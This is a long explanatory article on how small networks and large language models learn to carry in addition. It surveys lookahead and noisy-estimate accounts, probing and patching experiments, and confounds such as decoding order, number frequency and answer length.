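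Once the network has some information about a carry, other relationships become useful. Suppose one of two numbers has a 9 in the hundreds place. By itself, the 9 does not narrow down the hundreds digit of the answer. But if the hundreds column did not carry, the other number must have a 0 there, and the answer must have a 9. With four numbers, the clue is weaker but works the same way. The thousands digit of the answer is the carry out of the hundreds column, so learning it gives the network a clue to the hundreds digit. Learning the hundreds digit could then help with the tens, and so on.

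To test this account, the researchers calculated the mutual information between the digits in the questions and the network's predictions throughout training. For each digit, the mutual information approached its value in the training data at about the time the loss dropped. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any network that predicts a digit correctly will reproduce the relationships in the data, whatever its mechanism. The researchers say that the measurements do not directly identify how the network represents carries.

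### Removing the training signal for a digit

If the thousands digit provides the clue to the lower digits, as the mutual-information account proposes, then a network that cannot learn the thousands digit should also have trouble with the lower ones. A learning curve cannot test this prediction.

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues first replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Networks that wrote their answers in reverse then failed to learn any of the lower digits. Random answers also add noise to training, which could make everything harder to learn, so the researchers restored the correct answers and set the loss for the thousands digit to zero. Mistakes in this digit then no longer changed the network's parameters. After 800,000 training steps, the error rates for the hundreds, tens and units were still near 90%, the rate expected from guessing among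 ten digits.

This is much better evidence of a dependency than the original curves, because only the training signal for the thousands digit was missing. The questions and the targets for the lower digits were unchanged. Removing the signal for the hundreds digit had a similar effect on the tens and units.

The dependency was weaker in some other conditions. When the researchers randomised the tens digit, the network could still learn the units. When they randomised the hundreds digit in answers written from left to right, the network still learned the lower digits, but it took about 125,000 steps to learn the tens and 200,000 to learn the units, instead of 25,000 and 40,000.

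These experiments test how the network learns, which may differ from how the trained network calculates. A network might need the thousands digit to discover a method for the units digit, then apply that method without using the thousands digit. The experiments also don't show whether the network has separate digit skills or one estimate that becomes more precise. Without the thousands digit, the network has to learn only the last three digits of the total, and no single number in the question helps predict them, so a network that begins with a rough estimate of the total would also have nothing to start from.

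### When learning one skill disrupts another

An accuracy curve that falls for a time is harder to explain by a single skill that only improves. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues saw this when they trained a network to compare two four-digit numbers and answer ">", "<" or "=". They tested it on pairs that differed in only one digit, such as 9157 and 1157. The network first learned to compare numbers that differed only in the thousands digit, then got worse at it after about 200 training steps, and later recovered. Networks trained from two other starting points also got temporarily worse.

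The researchers suggest that learning to answer "=" interfered with comparing the thousands. The training data makes this plausible. A fifth of the pairs were deliberately identical, while only about eight of the 45,000 examples would be expected to differ only in the thousands. If the last three digits matched, the two numbers were therefore identical 99.9% of the time. A network that picked up this regularity would answer "=" to 9157 and 1157. A stronger tendency to answer "=" would be enough to cause this error, even if the network could still compare the first digits. If this explanation is right, the additional errors should be "=" rather than the wrong inequality sign.

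The ordinary test categories did not reveal this interference. They grouped pairs by how many leading digits were deliberately made the same, and the network improved on all the categories together. Whether accuracy curves rise together or at different times therefore does not, by itself, show whether the network is learning one skill or several.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found another case of this in three-digit addition. They first grouped answer digits by the shape of their loss curves, without using labels for which digits needed a carry. The groups largely matched the digit's position in the answer but did not separate digits with a carry from those without. Even in the group with the most carries, only 51% of the digits had one, about the share expected among all hundreds digits. They then split each change in loss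 into parts, each caused by the network's parameters moving in a different direction. Grouping the digits by the curves for these parts produced a group in which 97% had a carry. The ordinary curves had combined several changes and hidden the one related to carrying.

Changing the training data can test whether two skills compete, but it may also change how much practice the network gets. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues trained networks to sort four numbers, using either a mixture of three- and four-digit numbers or four-digit numbers only. The network took 310 steps to compare first digits with over 80% accuracy when trained on the mixture, and 130 steps when trained on four-digit numbers only. They attribute the difference to competition from learning to compare lengths. However, the test used only four-digit numbers, and all four numbers had four digits in only one in sixteen of the mixed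 training examples, so lack of practice could also explain the difference.

### Sums with the largest possible carries

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues also tested trained addition networks on unusual sums. One test set contained only sums with the largest possible carry in every column, which is 1 when adding two numbers, 2 for three and 3 for four. All the networks had scored above 97% on ordinary sums. The table compares their accuracy on this test set with how often such sums would occur at random.

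| Numbers added | Share of random sums with maximal carries | Accuracy on these sums |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 99.48% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 95.17% |

Accuracy falls as the carries get larger, but these sums also become much rarer. A million training examples would contain about 130,000 of them when there are two numbers to add and about 100 when there are four. The fall could come from larger carries, fewer training examples or having more numbers to add.

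With two numbers, as with the five-carry sums discussed earlier, a rule that always adds a carry would do just as well. Another of their test sets, which contained sums with totals within two of a multiple of 1,000, such as 890 + 109 = 999, is more informative. In most of these sums, the hundreds digits and the tens digits each add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units. Accuracy was 98.03%, an error rate about 200 times that on the sums with maximal carries.

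### Which claims need an intervention on training

Learning curves can show the order in which a network's answers improve, and they can rule out some dependencies. For example, if a network gets the thousands digit right while it is still guessing the units digit, it does not need the correct units digit to get the thousands digit right. A temporary fall in one category's accuracy is also evidence against a single skill that improves accuracy in every category.

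Accuracy curves cannot show that one skill makes another possible, since the unrelated tasks in *Physics of Skill Learning* were also learned one after another. To support that claim, a researcher has to prevent the network from learning the first skill and see whether it still learns the second. If category frequency might explain the order instead, the researcher can train another network with the two categories equally common and check whether the gap in learning time disappears.

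Linking an accuracy curve to a mechanism is harder still, because the internal change may not happen at the same time as the rise in accuracy. Barez and colleagues describe networks in which a circuit for modular addition, where the total wraps around at a fixed number, formed gradually while test accuracy stayed low. Accuracy jumped only later, when the circuit replaced memorised answers. In other experiments, many attention heads changed gradually and together produced a sudden improvement.

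Researchers can also intervene on the mechanism itself. Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the same token earlier. They form around the time models become much better at using earlier text, but this could be a coincidence. Disabling the heads in a trained model shows only that the model depends on them by that point. Barez and colleagues describe how Olsson and other researchers instead changed the network's design so that induction heads could form more easily. With this change, one-layer models developed an ability to learn from earlier text, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models developed it sooner.

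## What do carry categories show about large language models?

Most of the networks discussed so far learned only arithmetic, and researchers could retrain them to test an explanation. A large language model learns addition while learning to predict text, and retraining one is usually too expensive. Researchers therefore have to study the model's answers and, if the developer has released its parameters, its internal activity.

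*The Lookahead Limitation*, the source of the carry categories in the first section, combines both kinds of evidence. Baeumel and colleagues propose that language models look one digit ahead when writing a sum from left to right. In their account, the model picks one of the two possible carries at random if the next column doesn't determine the carry, as in the coin-flip lookahead described earlier.

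### Accuracy in five carry categories

The researchers gave each model 100 sums per category, in the form "147 + 255 =", and the model had to answer immediately. The table shows the percentage of answers whose first digit was right, next to the percentage the coin-flip rule predicts.

| Category | Coin flip | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, no nine | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
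| Carry from the units only | 100 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Direct carry from the tens | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry cascading through a nine | 50 | 68 | 77 | 94 | 100 |
| Nine, but no carry | 50 | 75 | 71 | 80 | 100 |

Llama-3 writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it has no later digits to look ahead to. The other three models write one digit at a time and are less accurate in the two categories with a nine, as the hypothesis predicts.

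However, the models do much better than a coin flip. For any rule that ignores the units, the accuracies in these two categories should add up to about 100%. The actual totals are 143% for Gemma-2-2B, 148% for Mistral and 174% for Gemma-2-9B. If all the answers are below 1,000, hundreds digits that sum to 9 rule out a carry. A model could use this, but it would raise the total to only about 122%.

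The totals also give a rough idea of how often the units affect a model's answer. If a model works out the full carry on some share of these sums and ignores the units on the rest, that share is the total minus 100%, which is 43% for Gemma-2-2B, 48% for Mistral and 74% for Gemma-2-9B. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to add a carry when it is unsure. This could explain why it does better on cascading carries than on sums with a nine and no carry, but not why it does well on both.

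The wrong answers don't fit a column-by-column rule either. For 246 + 155 = 401, a lookahead rule that misses the carry into the hundreds gives 3 for that digit. The tens digit is then 0, because the rule does include the carry from the units, and the answer is 301. According to Baeumel and colleagues, models that begin with 3 tend to write 391 instead. For 256 + 142 = 398, a rule that wrongly adds a carry to the hundreds would give 498, but the models tend to write 400. In both cases the model's answer is much closer to the correct total than the rule's answer, as if the model had some estimate of the whole sum.

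### Correcting the predicted accuracy

Baeumel and colleagues also predict how often the first digit should be right on ordinary sums. Two digits have 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. The rule gives the right first digit for every sum except 9, where its answer is a guess with a 50% chance of being right. They weight the 19 sums equally, which gives an expected accuracy of (18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/19, or 97.4%.

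The 19 sums are not equally likely, though. With uniformly random digits, a sum of 9 comes up 10% of the time, so the correct prediction is the 95% calculated earlier.

The same correction applies to sums of more numbers. With k numbers, for k up to 10, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to k − 1. The column's own digits do not determine the outgoing carry when their total ends in one of the k − 1 highest digits. For four numbers, these are totals ending in 7, 8 or 9. If the digits are uniformly random, every final digit of the total is equally likely, so the rule guesses with probability (k − 1)/10. Its accuracy is 1 − (k − 1)/20, which falls by five percentage points with each extra number.

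| Numbers added | Published prediction | With random digits | Best possible one-column rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 95% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 94% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 55% | 93% |

The test numbers ranged from 100 to 899, so the hundreds digits weren't quite uniform, but this changes the four-number prediction by only about 0.1 points.

The last column of the table matters more than the correction. It shows a rule that also uses one column of digits but picks the likelier carry instead of flipping a coin. For example, when four numbers are added and a column total ends in 7, the incoming carry changes the outgoing carry only if it is 3. A carry from the units column is 3 about 2% of the time. The likelier-carry rule would therefore assume the carry is not 3, while the coin-flip rule gets half of these sums wrong.

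Baeumel and colleagues describe their prediction as a precise upper bound on the accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma-2 models for up to 11 numbers. They report that the models fall somewhat below it when there are many numbers. If so, a short lookahead can't fully explain the decline. The models would also have to guess without regard to which carry is more likely, or have some other difficulty with long lists of numbers. The researchers suspect that models saw few such lists in training.

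### A model above the upper bound

Each model answered 5,000 sums of two numbers. Gemma-2-2B got the first digit right in 92.2% of them, Mistral in 94.0% and Gemma-2-9B in 98.8%. The first two scores are below the corrected prediction of 95%. Gemma-2-9B's score is above both that prediction and the published 97.4%, even though the rule is supposed to set an upper bound.

Guessing without using the units cannot explain Gemma-2-9B's 98.8% accuracy. The best rule that ignored the units would get only about 96% right, or roughly 200 errors in 5,000 sums, while Gemma-2-9B made about 60. That 96% already allows for the fact that all the answers in this dataset are below 1,000, which makes a nine without a carry slightly more common than usual. Some information about the units must therefore affect the model's first digit, as the category scores also indicate.

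The correction also changes which models seem to fit. In an earlier version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues wrote that the predicted accuracy of 97.4% matched the results "almost exactly", citing 97.12% for Gemma-7B and 94.60% for Mistral. The corrected prediction of 95% is close to Mistral's result, but Gemma-7B is more accurate than predicted.

Even Mistral's match is less convincing because its category scores don't fit its overall accuracy. Cascading carries make up about 4% of the sums in this dataset, and nines without a carry about 6%. Weighting Mistral's five category scores by how often each category occurs gives about 97%, three points above its measured 94.0%. Gemma-2-2B has a similar gap, with a weighted score of 95% and a measured accuracy of 92.2%, while the two figures for Gemma-2-9B nearly agree. For Mistral and Gemma-2-2B, the two weaker models, the sets of 100 sums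 seem to differ from ordinary sums in some way other than their carry categories.

### A rival explanation: a noisy estimate of the carry

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different account of carry errors. It proposes that a model estimates the lower columns' contribution as a continuous value, then rounds it down to get the carry. In 246 + 155, the last two digits of each number add up to 101. Dividing by 100 gives 1.01, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. In 256 + 142, they add up to 98, which gives 0.98 and a carry of 0. Both values are close to 1, so a small error in the estimate could produce the wrong carry.

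They tested this on 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers by Qwen3-4B, another model that writes one digit per token. Errors of exactly one were most common when the true value was close to a whole number and least common halfway between. A normally distributed error with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fitted the error rates with an R² of 0.80.

With the same error of 0.05, the noisy estimate would score at least 97% in the first three categories of the lookahead study's three-digit sums, 69% on cascading carries and 76% on sums with a nine and no carry. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75% in the last two. The match is this close partly by luck, because the 0.05 comes from a different model and a harder task. But a coin flip would give 50% in both categories, so the noisy estimate explains this model's scores better.

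The two explanations make the same broad prediction because a nine in the tens place puts the last two digits close to 100. Sorting the sums by how close their last two digits are to 100 would distinguish the explanations. The table gives the chance of a correct first digit under each explanation.

| Sum | Total of the last two digits | Coin-flip lookahead | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 + 155 = 400 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
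| 249 + 159 = 408 | 108 | 50% | 95% |
| 149 + 249 = 398 | 98 | 100% | 66% |

The first two sums belong to the same category, in which a carry cascades through a nine. They are equally hard for a one-column lookahead, but the second is much easier for a noisy estimate. In the third sum, the tens add up to only 8, so the lookahead rule gives a definite answer, but the estimate is still close to the threshold. A researcher who had kept the individual answers could compare the first two sums without running the model again.

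The errors that Bie and colleagues found at close carries in larger models are ambiguous in the same way. A column can total 10 through 5 + 5, which a one-column lookahead handles easily, or through 4 + 5 plus an incoming carry, which it does not. Because both cases are counted as close carries, the errors don't favor either explanation.

Wen and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a quantity from a network's internal state. They reconstructed each answer digit by combining one probe's estimate of the sum of a column's digits with another's estimate of the incoming carry. This gave the correct digit 86.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they replaced the estimated carry with the true one, but only to 90.5% when they replaced the estimated digit sum instead. The carry therefore seems to be the weaker part of the calculation.

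They could also change the output from one digit to the next by pushing the internal state in a particular direction, and states near a threshold needed a smaller push. This result is less decisive because they pushed the final layer's state along a line between states that produce different digits. Such a push would probably change the digit whether or not the model represents a continuous carry.

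### What probes can and cannot rule out

Baeumel and colleagues arrived at their hypothesis by probing. When a model was about to write the hundreds digit, they tried to predict all three digits of the answer from its internal state. In Mistral and Gemma-2-9B, the probes predicted the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit moderately well, but their accuracy on the units digit was below 24% in every layer, compared with 10% for guessing. They took this as evidence that the models don't use the units at this stage.

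But a model doesn't need the units digit of the answer to work out the first digit. It only needs to represent whether the units carry. Suppose its internal state contained that fact and nothing else about the units. A probe's best guess for the units digit would be 0 when there is a carry, which is right for 9 of the 45 carrying pairs, and 9 when there isn't, which is right for 10 of the other 55. The probe could therefore get the units digit right 19% of the time. A score below 24% is compatible with a model that always represents the carry correctly, so probing for the carry itself would be a better test.

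Other studies have probed for carries and found them easy to detect. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct that detected carries from the units, tens and hundreds with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19 of 32. Wen and colleagues' carry probe for Qwen3-4B was about 97% accurate.

A model does not necessarily use a carry that can be read from its internal state. Dalton could also read carries from Olmo-3-7B, so he tried to change them. Activation patching between the matched sums described earlier produced the predicted answer in none of 64 pairs. A method that learned which part of the state to swap succeeded in 1.6% of pairs at the first stage of post-training and 12.5% at the last. The carry might be spread across the network, or Dalton might have intervened in the wrong places.

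### Tracing the carry inside the models

Baeumel and colleagues had more success with a direct carry in Gemma-2-9B. While the model answered 347 + 231 = 578, they took a group of neurons in layers 28 to 31 that respond to the tens digits and replaced their activations with those from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens carry. If these neurons pass on the carry, the first digit of the answer should change from 5 to 6. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8.

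This is good evidence that information about the tens affects the hundreds digit as the hypothesis requires. It doesn't show that the units have no influence, because the test changed only the tens. A better test of the limit would use sums whose tens digits add to nine and replace the model's activity with activity from a sum whose units carry. If the hundreds digit never changed, the lookahead would stop after one column.

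An almost identical experiment on Llama-3-8B had a different result. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. When they changed the activity of the tens group as the model computed 347 + 231, the most strongly favoured new answer was 528, which has a new tens digit but no carry. If the group had also passed on the carry, the answer would have been 628. They concluded that the model handles carries elsewhere.

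The difference may come from how the models write numbers. Gemma-2-9B writes one digit at a time, so when it writes the hundreds digit, its tens neurons are mainly useful for signaling a carry. Llama-3 writes all three digits at once, so its tens neurons help write the tens digit. A result about how one model carries may therefore not apply to a model that splits numbers into tokens differently.

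### Longer carry chains

The three-digit sums test only chains of a single nine. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, tested chains of many lengths in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They paired sums that carry through a chain of nines with sums that have the same kind of chain but no carry. The table gives accuracy on sums with a carry, then without one. "Distance" is how many columns a digit is from the column that decides its carry, so a distance of 1 requires no nines and a distance of 4 requires three.

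| Model | Distance 1 | Distance 4 | Distance 6 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99% / 98% | 30% / 80% | 20% / 67% | 18% / 23% |
| Llama-2-7B | 91% / 98% | 48% / 44% | 17% / 12% | 1% / 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 99% / 99% | 81% / 37% | 50% / 32% | 25% / 27% |

At a distance of 4, the two accuracies add up to 110% for Mistral, 92% for Llama-2 and 118% for Gemma-7B. These totals are close to the 100% expected from a model whose answers don't depend on whether a carry is coming, and much lower than the totals for a single nine. Mistral tends to answer as if there were no carry and Gemma-7B as if there were one, so a test with only one kind of chain would make either model look much better or much worse than it is.

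The limited-lookahead account therefore fits long chains better than short ones. The influence of the lower digits seems to fade with distance rather than stop after one column. A noisy estimate would behave similarly, because three nines in a row bring the value within about 0.001 of the threshold. At greater distances the totals fall far below 100%, so the models must also make other errors. Wang and colleagues found that misaligned columns caused most of the errors on long random sums.

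They then looked for the attention heads that transmit carries. For a direct carry in Mistral, replacing what a single head reads changed the probability of the answer by up to about 50 percentage points. With one nine in between, the largest effect was only about 2 points, and it came from different heads. When they stopped the two most important heads from reading the deciding digits, accuracy on direct carries fell from 99% to 35% in Mistral and from 99% to 1.5% in Gemma-7B. The models then mostly answered as if there were no carry.

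This is consistent with Baeumel and colleagues' claim that models have a strong pathway for the next column and little beyond it. It doesn't explain how Mistral gets 77% and 71% of first digits right when there is one nine. Wang and colleagues replaced the information in one head at a time, so they could have missed a signal that many heads share.

Next, they tried to repair the models without training them. A program worked out whether each digit should receive a carry and where the carry came from. It then made the relevant heads pay more attention to that column, or ignore the next column if there was no carry. Mistral's accuracy rose from 2% to 38% on 20-digit sums but stayed close to zero on 60-digit sums. The gain on 20-digit sums shows that missing carry information caused a good part of the failures at that length. But the program had to supply the carry's location, so the experiment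 doesn't show that Mistral could have found it unaided.

Training on long chains had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on a mixture in which 30% of the sums had a carry chain and another 30% had a chain without a carry. When the training chains were up to 10 columns long, the model got 99.7% of carries from 4 columns away right and 91.7% of those from 10 columns away. It kept its old mechanism for short carries and developed new heads that find the deciding column directly. Disabling one of these heads reduced accuracy on carries from 4 columns away to 52% but did not affect short carries. Accuracy still fell sharply on chains longer than those in training.

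### When the answer fits in one token

Llama-3 seems to add accurately in all five original categories, so Baeumel and colleagues tested it on six-digit numbers, which it writes as two tokens of three digits. To get the first token right, the model must account for any carry from the last three columns before it writes them. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the thousands digit was right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% with a carry from the next column and 48% when a carry cascaded through a nine. The 8-billion-parameter version also did much worse on cascading carries.

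Baeumel and colleagues conclude that Llama-3 uses the same one-digit lookahead. The results suggest that it has difficulty with carries between tokens, but it handled cascades within a token almost perfectly. The test also included no carry-free sums with a nine in the hundreds, so it can't show whether the model was guessing, defaulting to no carry or confusing two nearby totals. Carries were not the only problem, since even on sums without them the larger model got each digit right only 70% to 79% of the time.

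Several internal studies describe how models add numbers that fit in one token:

- **A clock.** Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat at fixed intervals. The models add numbers much as one adds hours on a clock face, by combining their positions on the circles.
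- **A bag of heuristics.** Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range. No single neuron works out the sum, but together they favour the right answer.
- **Two parallel routes.** Anthropic researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). As Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues summarise it, one route estimates the rough size of the answer and the other works out its last digit.

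These accounts don't directly contradict the lookahead hypothesis, because a model that writes the whole answer at once has no later digits to anticipate. But they cast doubt on the idea that every model has a separate carrying step. In a model with two routes, one route could estimate that 47 + 28 is between 71 and 80 while the other finds that it ends in 5. Together they give 75 without an explicit carry. If the estimate were too low, the model might answer 65, which is also the answer it would give if it failed to carry. Such errors would lower accuracy on sums with carries even though the model has no separate carrying step.

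The two accounts can also overlap. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found that some neurons in their digit groups behaved like the heuristics. One neuron in the units group responded to even answers, and one in the hundreds group responded to answers from 900 to 999. They suggest that the heuristics may be parts of a digit-by-digit calculation. This was a small exploratory analysis, so it shows only that the two accounts are compatible.

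### Newer models and written reasoning

The results on lookahead and carry heads come mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, that answered without writing out their working. The lookahead limit isn't a general property of language models, because a model that writes out its working can start with the units and doesn't need to look ahead.

Smaller models don't always benefit from written reasoning. Dalton found that it raised the accuracy of the final version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct by 6.2 percentage points on problems where the model finished its answer both with and without reasoning, but made no significant difference at the two earlier stages he tested. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to add step by step. The model got 15% of 15-digit sums right and none of the 20-digit sums. In 19 of the 20 longest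 problems, it reached the limit of 1,536 tokens without giving an answer, so this failure is weak evidence about whether it could carry.

Bie and colleagues found that the larger models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less accurate on longer sums when asked for just the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were at close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the numbers. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed nearly all its errors.

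More recent models are much better at arithmetic. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without written reasoning, and 100% when the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared before the answer as filler. In an informal test from June 2026, *LLM Mental Math*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved every multiplication, including one with two nine-digit numbers that no model had solved in May 2025. Multiplication involves many carries, so these models can handle more than a one-column lookahead would allow. But neither test sorts problems by the length of their carry chains, so the scores don't show how much of a limit remains, if any.

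Rivadeneira Quintero's main experiment shows how easily a test can miss such a limit. He had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write new attention heads and neurons for addition into two small Qwen2.5 models, without training them on examples. All ten modified models got all 3,000 random sums right, with numbers of up to 30 digits. The mechanism is known because the agent designed it, and it has a limited lookahead. According to the agent's reports, a run of five to eight columns summing to 9, depending on the version, can make the addition fail. If the digits are random, a test of this size would contain only about 0.3 runs of five or more such columns on average, so one would expect a perfect score despite the limit.

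## What besides a missing skill can lower accuracy in one category?

A model that does badly on sums with long carry chains may be unable to carry that far. But those sums may also have longer answers, contain less familiar numbers or be marked more strictly, and any of these confounds could lower the score of a model that carries correctly. Some confounds come from the procedure that turns a network's predictions into an answer.

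### The order in which a model fills in its answer

Most of the models discussed so far generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with every position in the answer hidden and can fill the positions in any order. During training, an algorithm hides random tokens and adjusts the network to predict them from the visible ones. To answer a question, the network predicts a token for every hidden position, and a separate rule picks which position to fill next. Confidence decoding, a widely used rule, picks the position whose most likely token has the highest probability.

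Kim and No compared confidence decoding with filling in the units first and moving left. The network predicts every digit itself either way, but units-first decoding lets it work out each carry from the digit to the right. They trained small networks on the same 20,000 sums in three ways:

- **Random masking** is the standard method described above.
- **PUMA** trains the network on partly filled answers, in which the visible positions are those where the network was most confident.
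- **PAPL** hides random positions, but gives more weight to those where the network already assigns the correct token a high probability.

The table shows the percentage of answers that were entirely correct.

| Training | Decoding | Ordinary sums | Chains of 4 or more | Chains of 20 or more | Chains of 28 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | Confidence | 100 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
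| Random masking | Units first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PUMA | Confidence | 99.9 | 86.8 | 82.6 | 90.8 |
| PUMA | Units first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PAPL | Confidence | 99.9 | 91.4 | 46.2 | 2.6 |
| PAPL | Units first | 99.9 | 94.2 | 58.0 | 3.0 |

The PUMA network makes errors with confidence decoding but none with units-first decoding, using the same parameters. It can therefore work out each carry once it has the digit to the right, but someone who tested it only with confidence decoding could conclude that it had not fully learned to carry. Decoding order doesn't explain the PAPL network's failure on the longest chains, because that network gets about 97% of them wrong in either order.

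With confidence decoding, every wrong answer that Kim and No analysed from the random-masking and PUMA networks had an error in the column just above the carry chain. This column's own digits determine whether it sends out a carry, but its answer digit also depends on the carry coming in through the chain. The networks used the outgoing carry in place of the incoming one. For example, a column with 5 and 1 and an incoming carry should give 7, but the network wrote 6, because 5 + 1 sends out no carry. A column with 9 and 5 and no incoming carry should give 4, but the network wrote 5.

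The PUMA network filled this column before any digit of the chain in 751 of 2,281 sums, and it followed the faulty rule every time. The rule gave the right digit in 441 of these sums and the wrong one in the other 310, which account for most of the network's 332 wrong answers.

The same problem occurs in LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model trained on ordinary text. On 200 sums with a chain of 28 columns, it got 8.5% wrong with confidence decoding and none wrong with units-first decoding. Most of the wrong answers again had an error just above the chain, where the model gave the wrong digit an average probability of 96%. Accuracy with confidence decoding did not fall steadily with chain length either, since it was 87% for chains of 8 columns and 97.5% for chains of 20.

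In Sudoku, confidence decoding gave better results than the solver-based orders that Kim and No tried, so it isn't always the worse choice. The control is therefore to test the same parameters with more than one decoding order, and to attribute a failure to the network only if it persists across those orders. For a model that writes from left to right, a comparable test is to ask for the digits in reverse or let the model write out its working, although an unfamiliar format can itself cause errors.

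### Familiar numbers and familiar questions

A model may do worse in a category because its training data contained fewer similar examples. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers appeared in the training text of several GPT-style models. The models were more accurate on arithmetic questions with common numbers. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on questions with the most common tenth of terms than on those with the rarest tenth.

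Number frequency matters for carry categories because round numbers are common in text, and adding a number ending in 0 can't produce a carry in the units. Sums without carries will therefore tend to contain numbers that appear more often in text. The correlation between frequency and accuracy is also confounded, since common numbers are often small or round and may be easier for other reasons.

Swapping the two digits in a column of an addition problem changes the numbers without changing the carries or the answer. For example, swapping digits in 199 + 203 can give 299 + 103 or 193 + 209, which also equal 402. If a model's accuracy differs between such versions, the carry pattern can't be the cause. For small networks, researchers can also change the training data, as Quirke and colleagues did when they added long carry chains.

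A large model can also score lower in one category because questions from the other categories appeared in its training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Human contestants did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions, which suggests that the 2025 questions were not harder. The models did worse on the 2025 questions, possibly because they had seen some of the 2024 questions in training.

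### Answer length and lucky first digits

The extra digit in an overflow answer should by itself lower exact-match accuracy by only about one percentage point, if the model gets each digit right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The effect can be larger if the digit changes how the tokeniser splits the answer. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left keeps 957 as one token but splits 1007 into 100 and 7, so the answer's digits no longer line up with those in the question.

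The following invented figures show how length can create a carry gap. Suppose a model answers 1,000 sums of two numbers with three or four digits.

| Invented results | Three-digit answers | Four-digit answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 380 of 400 (95%) | 75 of 100 (75%) | 455 of 500 (91%) |
| At least one carry | 95 of 100 (95%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 395 of 500 (79%) |

Accuracy is 12 points lower on sums with a carry because their answers are usually longer. Most of them have four-digit answers, while most sums without a carry have three-digit answers. Among answers of the same length, carries make no difference to accuracy.

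This conclusion depends on the 100 sums with four-digit answers and no carry, such as 1203 + 2345 = 3548. If every number added had three digits, there would be no such sums, because two three-digit numbers can't have a four-digit sum without a carry. A low score on four-digit answers could then mean that the model had trouble with the length or that it missed the last carry, and no reweighting could separate the two. A researcher could avoid this problem by including longer numbers, leaving out sums that overflow, or padding every answer with zeros to the same length, as Kim and No did, though a language model may have seen little text in that padded format.

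Guessing can create a gap in the opposite direction. When the sum of two numbers from 100 to 999 overflows to four digits, it always begins with 1, because it is at most 1998. A sum that doesn't overflow never begins with 1, because it is between 200 and 999. A model that always began its answer with 1, without adding anything, would therefore get every first digit right in the overflow category and every one wrong elsewhere.

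A similar problem affects tests with few possible answers. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve language models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. They did best at detecting contradictions between two passages, averaging 91.5% accuracy. But the correct answer was "No" for 53 of the 62 questions in that category, so always answering "No" would score 85.5%, and two models scored lower. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on "Yes" questions and "No" questions, would be only 50% for this strategy.

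### Puzzles that collapse with size

The most public dispute over this kind of evidence concerned the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know how well reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, cope as a problem grows. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
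- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding or jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy was high on the smallest puzzles but fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about eight disks. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that size, even though they had room for more. They concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving abilities.

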